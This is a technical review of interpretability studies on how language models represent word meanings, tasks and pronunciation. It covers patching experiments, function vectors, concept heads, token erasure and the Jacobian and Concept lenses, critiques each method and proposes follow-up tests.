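Vector arithmetic can show that hidden states contain a relation, but not that the model uses it to generate text. Patching tests this more directly by copying an activation from one run of the model (the source) into another (the target). For example, if a vector holds the meaning of "book", putting it into a prompt about lemons should make the model write "book" instead.

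### One meaning averaged over several languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used patching to find out whether Llama-2-7b represents a word's meaning separately from its language. Each of their prompts contains five solved translations and a sixth word to translate. In one example, the source prompt translates "book" from German to Italian, and the target prompt translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token of the source prompt into the last position of the target prompt, one layer at a time. Over 200 pairs of prompts, the typical results were:

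| Layer patched | Output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without the patch |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the patch changes the language but not the meaning. The output language therefore reaches the last position before the meaning does. Dumas and colleagues mention that other researchers found the opposite order when models recall facts, so the order may depend on the task.

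Two explanations fit these results. The hidden state at a word may be the sum of a meaning part, which all languages share, and a language part. Alternatively, the model may have unrelated vectors for "Buch" and "libro", and a separate way of translating between each pair of languages. Averaging helps to distinguish the two. If the hidden state for "book" in language i is m + lᵢ, then over five languages

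average hidden state = m + average of l₁, …, l₅

and the meaning m survives intact. If the vectors were unrelated, their average would be a mixture that no translation mechanism had learned to read.

Dumas and colleagues averaged hidden states from five source prompts, each with a different input language, and inserted the average at the last token of the French word, at a chosen layer and every later one. A single German source was enough to make the model write the German word's meaning in Chinese, as long as the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. The five-language average made the right Chinese word even more likely. Averaging over several prompts with the same two languages gave no improvement, so the gain did not come from smoothing out differences between prompts alone. They report the same benefit in other models, including Llama-2-70b and Aya 23, a model trained specifically for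 multilingual use.

This comparison is weakened because Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so the average included a hidden state from the word the model had to write. This could explain part of the improvement, but not the successful transfer from German alone.

A second experiment avoids the overlap when the output is English. Dumas and colleagues averaged hidden states from prompts that contained no English and inserted them into a prompt for a dictionary definition. A separate model scored how close the resulting definitions were to reference definitions. They scored about as high as or higher than the definitions Llama-2-7b generated when given the word itself, and averaging over languages again improved the scores slightly.

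These results rule out unrelated vectors for each language, but not milder entanglement of concept and language. If the vectors for "Buch" and "libro" differ but point in roughly the same direction, their average may still work even if neither contains a part completely independent of language. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also tested only simple concepts, not words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

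### Moving the outputs of concept heads

Dumas and colleagues moved whole hidden states, so their experiment does not identify the components that carry the meaning. Feucht and colleagues adapted it to the heads that they had found by testing how models copy names. They

1. ran a source prompt that translated the Spanish "niño" ("child") into Italian, and saved the outputs of the top concept heads at the last token;
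2. ran a target prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese, replacing the same heads' outputs at the last token with the saved ones;
3. let the model write ten tokens, repeating the replacement for each.

Llama-2-7b wrote "孩子", the Chinese word for "child". The saved outputs therefore determined the word's meaning, while the target prompt determined its language. The copying score left open whether these heads carry meaning or only spelling. This result suggests they carry meaning, because the spelling of "niño" alone would be little help in writing "孩子".

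The effect was strongest with about 80 heads. Feucht and colleagues plot the success rate and the model's ordinary translation accuracy but don't give numbers for either in the text. The success rate should be compared with ordinary accuracy, because a patch is unlikely to produce words that the model cannot translate. A success rate of 40% would be impressive if the model normally translated 50% of the words correctly, but much less so if it normally translated 90%.

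The scoring is also generous. An answer counts as correct if either the generated text or the expected word contains the other, so "图书馆" ("library") would count as correct when the expected word is "书" ("book"). Short Chinese words make such accidental matches more likely, so the success rate is easier to interpret alongside the rate at which the same words appear without the patch.

The researchers tested three combinations of languages, and both Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b showed the effect. The transfer was weakest from French–English prompts to German–Russian ones, the same combination in which another group of heads was best at changing the output language.

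### Function vectors and the output language

That other group carries information about the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified these heads using prompts with solved examples of tasks such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. They recorded each head's average output on a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the task was no longer clear, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts:

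head score = P(correct answer, with the average patched in) − P(correct answer, shuffled prompt)

They averaged this score over tasks and selected the highest-scoring heads, 10 in GPT-J and 20 in Llama-2-7b. The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on that task. Todd and colleagues added it to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model's layers. Average accuracy on six tasks was:

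| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama-2-70b | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures include only questions that the model answered correctly when it saw ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

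A single function vector can produce antonyms in both directions, from "hot" to "cold" and from "cold" to "hot", which no constant word offset can do. This works because later layers process the sum of the vector and the hidden state. Adding the vector in late layers has much less effect, so Todd and colleagues concluded that the vector triggers non-linear computation in the layers that follow.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, but could not get them to work on Gemma 3 without examples in the prompt. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how far their output on a task departs from their expected output on general text. In its "language" comparison, this method and the patching score agreed on only two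 of ten heads, so whether a head counts as a function vector head depends partly on the selection method.

Feucht and colleagues patched the function vector heads between translation prompts in the same way as the concept heads. When they moved the heads' outputs from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian. Patching the concept heads had changed the word's meaning but not the output language.

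This contrast did not hold for every language pair. Patching function vector heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt to a Japanese–Chinese one did not make the model write Italian. In the successful case, the new language was English, which also makes up most of the training text. Disrupting the heads that identify the task may therefore just make the model default to English. Patching in the outputs from an unrelated task, such as naming capitals, would test this. If the model still switched from Russian to English, the switch would not depend on transferring an instruction to write English.

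The two groups also share their top-scoring head in both Llama models, so patching 80 concept heads probably transfers some task information along with the meaning. This could explain why the concept patch worked least well for the French–English source. If the patch also transferred the signal to write English, the model might have written the right word in English when Russian was required. Repeating the experiment without the shared head, and then with only that head, would show how much of each effect depends on it.

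### Whether the shared meaning is English

A representation of "book" shared by several languages could be neutral between them or lean towards English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024) applied the logit lens to the middle layers of Llama-2 during simple multilingual tasks. According to Dumas and colleagues, the readout showed English words before words in the target language, whatever the languages of the prompt. They still consider this consistent with a concept space that does not depend on the prompt's language.

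Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, conclude instead that language models make key decisions in a space closest to English. They applied the logit lens to sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and found that representations close to English came first for words with substantial meaning. They also steered the models by adding vectors to their activations, which worked better when they calculated the vectors from English text than from text in the language of the input and output.

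The logit lens alone cannot settle the dispute, because it can only return tokens from the vocabulary, and no token is neutral between languages. Even a language-neutral vector for "book" would be closest to some language's word, probably the English one if the model was trained mostly on English. Steering is stronger evidence because it changes the output, but vectors calculated from English may work better only because the models are best at English and represent the intended property more cleanly there.

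The averaging experiment shows that the source prompts do not need to include English, since none of the five did. Their average could still lie close to the vector for the English word. A representation can be shared across languages and still lean towards English. Feucht and colleagues call the concept heads' representations language-agnostic, but add that these are "likely biased towards English".

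Meanings that English does not distinguish would provide a better test. English uses "know" for both people and facts, while German uses "kennen" for people and "wissen" for facts, and Spanish similarly separates "conocer" from "saber". Researchers could patch hidden states from "kennen" into a prompt that requires a Spanish answer. If the model reliably wrote "conocer", the representation would preserve a distinction that the English word lacks. If it often wrote "saber", English might have shaped the representation more strongly.

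### A feed-forward update that works like "get capital"

So far, the patches have moved a word's meaning or a task. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* instead examines how a model gets from a country to its capital. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gave GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, one solved example followed by the question "What is the capital of Poland?" They then read the top token at each layer with the logit lens. It was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. The change came from the feed-forward part of layer 19, which added a vector o to the hidden state:

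hidden state for "Poland" + o = hidden state for "Warsaw"

To find out whether o would work for other countries, the researchers put it into meaningless prompts such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The unaltered model continues this pattern with "China", and nothing in the prompt mentions capitals. They replaced the feed-forward outputs in layers 18 to 23 with o, and "Beijing" became the most likely next token. They did the same for capitalising words and putting verbs in the past tense, each time using a vector from a single ordinary prompt:

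| Task | Correct answer ranked first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | 37% |
| Capitalising a word ("brown" to "Brown") | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

The vector usually raised the rank of the correct answer, but often not to first place. Correct capitals rose from roughly tenth place to third, and regular past-tense verbs from seventh to third. The capital vector also worked for American states, although it came from a question about a country. These rankings cover the whole vocabulary, so third place is a good result, but it doesn't rule out that other mechanisms contribute when the model answers normally.

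This test avoids an ambiguity in Tang and colleagues' swaps of fitted subspaces, which could have transferred an answer instead of a relation. The vector here came from a question about Poland, so transferring the answer would have produced "Warsaw", not "Beijing". The six replaced feed-forward parts also could not look up China's capital, because their outputs were fixed. However, the attention heads in those layers still ran normally and may have retrieved information about Beijing from the earlier occurrences of "China".

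It is also unclear how specific the vector is. Merullo and colleagues compared their results with the unaltered model but not with other vectors, so o might partly mean "write the name of a city". One of its errors, giving Vienna as the capital of Armenia, would fit that reading. Checking whether "Shanghai" rises as much as "Beijing" would help to test it.

When GPT2-Medium is asked for Poland's capital without a solved example, it tends to begin a full sentence, "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". Inserting the capital vector raised accuracy on such questions from 5.6% to 33.0%. Some of this improvement probably comes from the model naming the city immediately, as the scoring requires.

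### Where the update appears and where it does not

Merullo and colleagues found the same sequence, the input word followed by the answer, in models of up to 176 billion parameters. Transferring the vectors gave less consistent results. In GPT-J, it worked well for capitalisation but only weakly for capital cities and past tense. The researchers note that the best layers for the replacement vary between models, so the weaker results may partly reflect a poor choice of layers.

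The sequence disappeared when the prompt already contained the answer. If the prompt stated that Warsaw was Poland's capital, "Warsaw" became the top token without "Poland" appearing first. Removing feed-forward parts also did less harm then. The researchers tested this with questions about the colours of objects that required the model to either copy a colour word exactly or capitalise it. With 24 feed-forward parts removed from BLOOM, the largest model, accuracy fell by 17% on copying but dropped to 1% on capitalising. Copying seems to rely mainly on attention, as in the experiments on concept and token heads.

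The type of relation matters too. Merullo and colleagues looked for the sequence in six further tasks:

| Task | Type | GPT2-Medium's accuracy | Input word, then answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to nationality | Many-to-one | 73.2% | No |
| Country to language | Many-to-many | 71.2% | No |
| Animal to broader category | Many-to-many | 30.4% | No |
| "Able" to "unable" | One-to-one | 12.0% | Yes |
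| "Become" to "becomes" | One-to-one | 22.4% | Yes |
| Singular to plural noun | One-to-one | 51.6% | Only sometimes |

The model was good at nationalities and languages, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why the sequence was missing. A constant offset also cannot express these relations exactly. But noun plurals show that a one-to-one relation does not guarantee the sequence. This evidence comes from reading the layers, not from transferring vectors, so it is weaker than the evidence for the three main tasks.

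The capitalisation vector also worked less well when the answer was split into several tokens, such as "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple". The vector then has to turn "purple" into "Pur", which begins many other words. This makes the mechanism harder to connect with concept heads, which Feucht and colleagues selected for their ability to copy names that span several tokens.

### A theory of how training could produce the sum

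Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, study when training would lead a transformer to answer by adding a task vector to a word. In their model, each task has a direction a, such as "capital of". A second direction b, at right angles to a, distinguishes the words within the task. Ignoring noise and unrelated meanings, the vectors are

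query word = 0.1a + b

correct answer = a + b

The value of 0.1 reflects plots of GPT2-Medium's layer 22, where countries extended only slightly in the direction of the task vector and capitals much further. Adding a to the query word gives 1.1a + b. If a and b have length 1 and are perpendicular, the cosine similarity of this sum is 0.999 with the correct answer, 0.74 with the query word, and 0.05 with a − b, the answer to the task's other query. The correct answer therefore has the highest similarity by a wide margin, even with the query word among the candidates.

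The additive relation is thus built into the data model. Bu and colleagues prove that gradient descent can teach a simplified transformer to extract *a* from the examples in a prompt, but the result depends on the training text. Sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris" name the task separately from the country, and a model trained on enough of them can retrieve *a* almost cleanly and make arbitrarily few errors. Training on bare lists such as "Japan Tokyo France Paris" also teaches the model to copy *b* from the examples. The *b* from "Tokyo" interferes with the question about another country, and in simulations the error rate stayed at about 0.2.

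The proof assumes that the directions for different tasks are perpendicular and that every word is a single token. Within a task, the words differ only in whether they contain b or −b, so there are only two query-answer pairs, far fewer than in a real relation such as country to capital. The simplified transformer has one attention layer and no separate feed-forward layer, although feed-forward layers produced the update in GPT2-Medium. Bu and colleagues limit their claims to some single-token recall tasks. Their theory makes it more plausible that training on ordinary factual sentences could produce this mechanism, but it does not predict which relations a real model will handle this way.

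### Comparing the update with Athens − Greece

Feucht and colleagues speculate that the "get capital" updates "may be the very same vectors" as Athens − Greece after the concept lens is applied. The updates occur in fairly late layers, when concept heads could already have copied the word's meaning. Later feed-forward parts may therefore have learned to use vectors in the form that concept heads write, which is roughly the form the lens gives hidden states.

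This is a reasonable guess for capitals, but the other relations suggest that it would not hold generally. Merullo and colleagues' transfer worked best for capitalisation, which changes a word's written form and so seems better suited to the token lens. Noun plurals worked through both lenses, yet GPT2-Medium only sometimes showed the expected sequence of input word and answer. The positions also differ, since Athens − Greece comes from places where the model has just read a name, while the update occurs where the model is about to write one.

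Measuring the angle between the two vectors would be a start, but it wouldn't settle the matter. With a cosine similarity of 0.6, for example, they would clearly be related, but removing the shared direction from the update would still leave 80% of its length. That remainder might be what produces the capital. A patching test could determine which part matters:

1. In Llama-2-7b, use half of the countries to find late feed-forward updates that produce capitals, and average them to get u.
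2. For the same countries, apply the concept lens to the hidden states of each capital and country, subtract the country from the capital, and average the results to get r. Scale r to the same length as u.
3. Put the remaining countries into meaningless prompts, insert u or r in place of the late feed-forward outputs, and count how often the correct capital ranks first.
4. In ordinary questions about capitals, remove the part of each late feed-forward output that lies along r, and measure how far accuracy falls.

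For a feed-forward output f, step 4 replaces it with

f − (f · r / |r|²) r

Step 3 tests whether r can produce the answer, and step 4 tests whether the model normally needs that direction. Both are necessary to evaluate the suggestion:

| r works as well as u | Removing r prevents correct answers | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The two vectors do largely the same job |
| Yes | No | r can produce capitals, but the model has another way to do so |
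| No | Yes | r contains something necessary, but not the whole update |
| No | No | There is little support for the suggestion |

A good control for the average offset is the average offset from countries to large cities that are not their capitals. If that vector also made "Beijing" the top answer, r might only be moving the output towards city names. Pairing capitals with the wrong countries doesn't provide a control for the average, because the average capital minus the average country is the same however they are paired. Mismatched pairs do work for single offsets, so researchers could compare Athens − Greece with Athens − France. They should also try the offset without the lens, since the raw version might work just as well.

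The lens's output has no natural scale, so matching the length of u may make r too weak or too strong, which could explain a poor result for r in step 3. Researchers could choose the strength and layers using the first half of the countries, then keep them fixed for the rest.

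## Which layers and token positions hold a word's meaning

A claim about where a language model stores a word's meaning can refer to at least four things: the embedding table, the weights of the layers, the hidden states, or directions within the hidden states. The embedding table and weights stay fixed after training, while hidden states and the directions within them exist only while the model processes a text.

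| Place | What it would mean for "cardinals" | Evidence that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | The rows for "card" and "inals" | Probes and interventions on those rows |
| Weights that assemble the meaning | Whatever turns the two fragments into a bird or a bishop | Ablation of the model's components |
| Token position and layer | The hidden state at "inals", from some layer onwards | Readouts at every layer; patching whole hidden states |
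| Directions in the hidden state | The part that separates birds from bishops | Vector arithmetic; patching subspaces |

Feucht and colleagues fixed the position in advance at the last token of each word, so their arithmetic experiments test directions at that position. Their ablations concern the weights of attention heads that copy a meaning once it exists. Neither tests how the meaning gets to the last token.

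### Why researchers look at the last token

Since a model reads from left to right, only the last token of a name can draw on all the others, as "inals" draws on "card". *Token Erasure* (Feucht et al.) cites earlier research on factual recall that fits this, including a study that located facts about the Space Needle mainly at "le", the last token of the name. There are exceptions, since a model may be able to identify the Eiffel Tower from just "The", "E" and "iff".

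If the last hidden state represents the whole name, it might also encode the earlier tokens, such as "Star" at the last token of "Star Wars". Feucht and colleagues tested this with linear probes that predict a nearby token from a hidden state. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each distance, from three tokens back to one token ahead, on 428,000 tokens of mixed text. They then tested the probes on names from 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b had completed correctly, and on multi-token words from 500 Wikipedia articles.

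At the last token of a name or word, the probes quickly lost the ability to identify the preceding tokens, and even the current one, in the early layers. The first and middle tokens of names showed a weaker drop, and other kinds of token showed none. At single-token names, the probes could still identify the preceding token at rates near 100%. The loss therefore seems to occur when the model combines tokens. Llama-3-8b showed the same pattern.

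The researchers turned this loss into a score for any sequence of n tokens:

erasure score = (own drop + drops inside − drops outside) / (1 + 2n)

A drop is the probability the layer-1 probe assigns to the correct token, minus the probability the layer-9 probe assigns to it. "Own drop" is the drop in predicting the last token from its own hidden state. The other terms are the drops in predicting the two tokens before each token from that token's hidden state. Each of these is added to the score if the earlier token belongs to the sequence and subtracted if it doesn't. For example, "Calgary" is split into "Cal", "g" and "ary". A drop in predicting "Cal" from the hidden state at "g" raises the score of the full name but lowers the score of the sequence "g", "ary".

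Feucht and colleagues used the score to divide the Wikipedia articles into segments. For Llama-2-7b, the segments included about 1,800 recurring sequences, such as "Mediterranean" and "North Dakota", and 44.9% of these were multi-token words or names. But the method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, and others were longer phrases such as "gold medalists". Erasure is clear on average, but it does not reliably show whether the model treats a particular sequence as a unit.

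"Erasure" may also be too strong a word, because the model might still be able to recover the earlier tokens in another way. The researchers trained each probe on all kinds of tokens, so its failure at the end of a name shows only that the earlier tokens are no longer encoded in the usual format.

### Assembling words from pieces

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether Llama-2-7b distinguishes real words from nonsense. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 English words, each two to four tokens long, while keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier then labelled each last-token hidden state as a word or nonword according to its four nearest neighbours. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. At the second-to-last token of words with three or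 more tokens, accuracy reached only 61%. It should have been higher there if the classifier had only detected familiar pairs of tokens.

The researchers used two methods to find out which word a hidden state represents. For words that normally have their own token, they split the word artificially ("cats" into "ca" and "ts") or added a typo that broke it into pieces, then checked whether the last hidden state was closest to the original word's embedding. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no such embedding, so the researchers put the hidden state into a new prompt, in place of X in "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", and checked whether the model wrote the word.

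| Input to Llama-2-7b | Best layers | Success at best layers | Success in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token word, artificially split | About 15 | Over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single-token word with a typing error | About 15 | About 40% | 66% |
| Word the tokenizer always splits | 5–7 | 64% | 77.4% |

The last row helps interpret token erasure. The model reproduced every token of the word from one vector, so that vector must determine the spelling, even if a linear probe cannot recover the earlier tokens. Once a hidden state identifies "northeastern", later layers can produce "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" from the word's identity. This may partly explain why the token lens works at last tokens at all.

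The layer also differs between rows, probably because the readouts test different properties. Comparison with the embedding table succeeds only if the hidden state resembles an embedding. The repetition prompt passes the hidden state through the whole model again, so the vector only has to be usable by the model. A word's hidden state could be usable at layer 5 but not resemble the word's embedding until layer 15. Because results depend on the readout, the 22.6% of words that the model never repeated may also have had a whole-word vector that this prompt failed to reveal.

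Kaplan and colleagues then looked for the components that assemble the word. In two-token words, the second token attends strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and this attention then falls by up to about 90%. Feed-forward networks then seem to continue the assembly. In the experiment with typing errors, their outputs matched the intended word in at least one layer 70% of the time, usually a few layers before the hidden state did.

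To test whether these outputs matter, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, in about one or two layers per word. The share of hidden states that matched the word fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random feed-forward outputs had almost no effect. The drop is weak evidence that the model uses these outputs. The researchers removed the vectors that pointed towards a word and then measured how far the hidden state pointed towards it, so a drop was likely whether or not the model used those vectors.

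A second test avoids the problem by measuring the model's answers. The researchers split the names of countries and asked for their capitals:

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name intact | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Split, random feed-forward outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, outputs matching the country removed | 41% |

The gap of 33 points between the last two rows is good evidence that the model uses these outputs to identify the country.

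The assembled vectors can replace the original tokens. Kaplan and colleagues added them to the vocabulary as new entries, so that each word became a single token. On Arabic Wikipedia, Llama-2-7b correctly predicted the new tokens 40.2% of the time, compared with 41.3% for the first token of the same words under the old vocabulary. New entries made by averaging the embeddings of the fragments reached 11.7%. The method required a short training run to adjust the new entries, but the model's own weights did not change.

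These results and the experiments on copying heads suggest that attention first gathers the fragments at the last token, feed-forward parts then supply the whole word, and concept heads in the early-to-middle layers copy it to other positions. If so, the knowledge that "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" spell a compass direction would be mainly in the feed-forward weights, which the concept lens leaves out. However, nobody has traced the whole sequence for a single set of words.

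### Sounds in the same vector

The vector for a word can contain information about its pronunciation as well as its meaning and written form. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, looked for pronunciation in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model trained only on text. They trained a linear probe to take a single-token word's row in the embedding table and predict which of 44 English speech sounds the word contains. The probe was right for about 96% of words. With random vectors instead of embeddings, it was still right for 42%, presumably by memorising words or guessing common sounds, so the gap between the two figures is better evidence that the embeddings encode pronunciation than the 96% alone.

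The probe also supplies a vector for each sound, which makes a form of vector arithmetic possible. The researchers asked the model for words that rhyme with "leet", but first changed the embedding of "leet":

new embedding = old embedding + c × (vector for the vowel in "let" − vector for the vowel in "leet")

As the researchers increased c, the model's outputs shifted from words with the old vowel to words with the new one. The model therefore responds to these directions, although large values of c may produce embeddings unlike any it normally receives. The directions are not fully independent. After a small step from "store" towards the vowel in "let", the model output words with the vowel in "leet".

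One attention head carries much of the information about a word's sound to the position where the model writes the rhyme. McLaughlin and colleagues patched activations between prompts about "clean" and "track" and measured how far each component shifted the answer between "keen" and "back". Head 13 in layer 12 scored 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.19 for the next component and an average of 0.002. The logit lens decodes the head's output into similar-sounding tokens, some in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese script.

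In 100 prompts that the researchers judged by hand, the model never found a rhyme when fewer than five of the head's top ten tokens sounded like the target. This boundary is somewhat subjective because it depends on their judgment.

Words with different spellings can share a sound, and in this experiment the model grouped sounds across scripts. Pronunciation therefore doesn't fit well in a token subspace whose heads copy exact tokens, and it isn't part of a word's meaning either. It may have its own directions, or it may overlap with both the token and concept subspaces. The experiment used single-token words, so it also doesn't show whether the last token of "waxwing" carries the sound of the whole word or only of "wing".

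### The Jacobian lens

Two methods from 2026 try to read what a hidden state represents without choosing a property such as pronunciation in advance. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens. They applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large model from the company Anthropic, which presented the work to general readers in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The method has three steps:

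1. For one layer, calculate how a small change in the hidden state at a position would change the final hidden state there and at every later position. The table of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over many positions and 1,000 texts to get one matrix J for the layer.
3. Multiply a hidden state h by J and convert the result into token scores.

In symbols, with W_U again standing for the unembedding matrix,

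scores = W_U · normalise(J h)

If J leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the ordinary logit lens. J matters when later layers move information to new directions. Suppose these layers turn every hidden state (x, y) into (y, x), and the unembedding row for "birds" is (0, 1). For the hidden state (3, 0), the logit lens gives "birds" a score of 0, but the Jacobian lens first turns (3, 0) into (0, 3) and gives "birds" a score of 3. Averaging over many texts is meant to find what a hidden state generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

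The lens can show words that appear nowhere in the text. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it showed "spider" in Sonnet 4.5's intermediate layers. Swapping the component for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, and similar swaps succeeded for 70% of 50 such prompts. A model can therefore use a word's meaning at positions where no part of the word has appeared, and looking only at the word's own last token would miss these positions.

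A single swap can also change the model's answers about several relations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language and continent. Across 16 relations between words, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 cases after such swaps, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked well for countries but poorly for small numbers.

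Gurnee and colleagues found readable content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier readouts were mostly noise, and later ones mostly showed the next token. In a 32-layer model, this range would be roughly layers 12 to 29, much later than the layers from which Llama-2-7b could repeat split words. Both results can be right, since a model may identify a word before it holds the word in a form ready for use in an answer. The researchers acknowledge that the early layers might contain such content in a form that their lens cannot detect.

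An attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 failed. A self-described beginner compared the two lenses on small versions of the model, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. On 60 prompts, the Jacobian lens was worse at ranking the model's next token in all 11 layers tested in the smaller version and in 22 of 23 in the larger one, with the remaining layer nearly tied. It also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead, which is a more serious failure because the method averages over later positions.

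This result is a reason for caution with small models, but weak evidence against the main findings. Next-token accuracy is a poor measure of a lens meant to show unspoken intermediate concepts, and it was low in most layers of Sonnet 4.5 too. The test estimated J from at most 150 texts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Tests on larger open models are more useful, because nobody outside Anthropic can fully check the results for Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are not public.

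### A different method called Concept Lens

The Jacobian lens can return only single tokens, so "black hole" appears at best as "black". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* proposes a method for longer names and calls it Concept Lens. Despite the name, it is unrelated to the concept lens of Feucht and colleagues:

| Method | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concept lens of Feucht and colleagues | One matrix, the sum of 80 heads' OV matrices | A transformed vector, for use in arithmetic |
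| Jacobian lens | One matrix per layer, an average effect on later output | A ranked list of tokens |
| Concept Lens of 2026 | A procedure that searches for phrases and scores them | A ranked list of tokens and phrases |

The researchers illustrate the procedure with a question whose answer is "event horizon", so the model should infer "black hole" first. In the first stage, the model completes highly ranked tokens from an existing lens, such as "black", with the original prompt in view, producing candidates such as "black hole". The second stage puts each candidate into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember it, followed by the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris." It subtracts what is typical for each position from the hidden states over that sentence, averages them, and compares the result with the original hidden state.

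This design assumes that a concept remains readable after the model has moved on to other text. A test on 500 ordinary words supports this, adding to the evidence that the last token is not the only place to look. The researchers split words such as "airport" into "air" and "port", derived a vector from the later sentence, and compared it with the Jacobian-lens directions of all 500 words. The right word ranked first in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model, compared with at most 66.8% when they used the first fragment or the average of both.

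The main test used 2,400 prompts, each of which required an unstated multi-token concept, and five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Rank@10 is the share of prompts for which the right concept appeared among the top ten entries in at least one of the chosen middle layers:

| Method | Average Rank@10 |
|---|---|
| Concept Lens starting from the Jacobian lens | 36.6% |
| Concept Lens starting from R-lens, another token-level method | 54.5% |
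| Template Lens, which needs a list of concepts in advance | 21.7% |

Counting a success in any layer gives each method many chances, so these figures don't mean that a typical hidden state reveals the concept half the time. Most failures came from the search for candidates. When the researchers added the right concept to the list, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases.

The first stage also has access to the prompt, which often makes the concept easy to guess. Given the prompt and the right first token, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time. The second stage limits this problem by ignoring how likely the model was to propose each phrase. But a phrase related to the prompt could still score well because it shares a topic with the hidden state. Swapping the derived vectors also reportedly shifts the models' answers in the expected direction, which is harder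 to explain by topic alone.

### Information that a model does not use

Lenses, like probes, can find information that plays no part in the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues found a clear case. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and set different tasks. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in every task, and the researchers replaced its component with the one for "French":

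| Task | After the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
| Name a famous author in the language | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Still correct |

The model must represent Spanish somehow to continue the passage, but it did not rely on the component the lens found. So the same readout showed information that the model used for some tasks but not others.

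A readout can also miss information that the model has. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but the readout showed no character counts. The counts did appear when the researchers asked the model for the width. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information or does not use it.

The researchers also measured how much of a concept's vector matters for naming it. They averaged out what different concepts had in common, then split each remaining vector into a part built from 16 Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. An equally large swap of the remainder did so in 5%.

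If Llama-2-7b is similar, the distance between two raw hidden states may depend mostly on information that has little to do with naming the words. A lens that reweights the directions could then improve the arithmetic considerably. But the other 93% may still be useful, because a model continuing a Spanish passage can use information outside the directions it needs for naming things.
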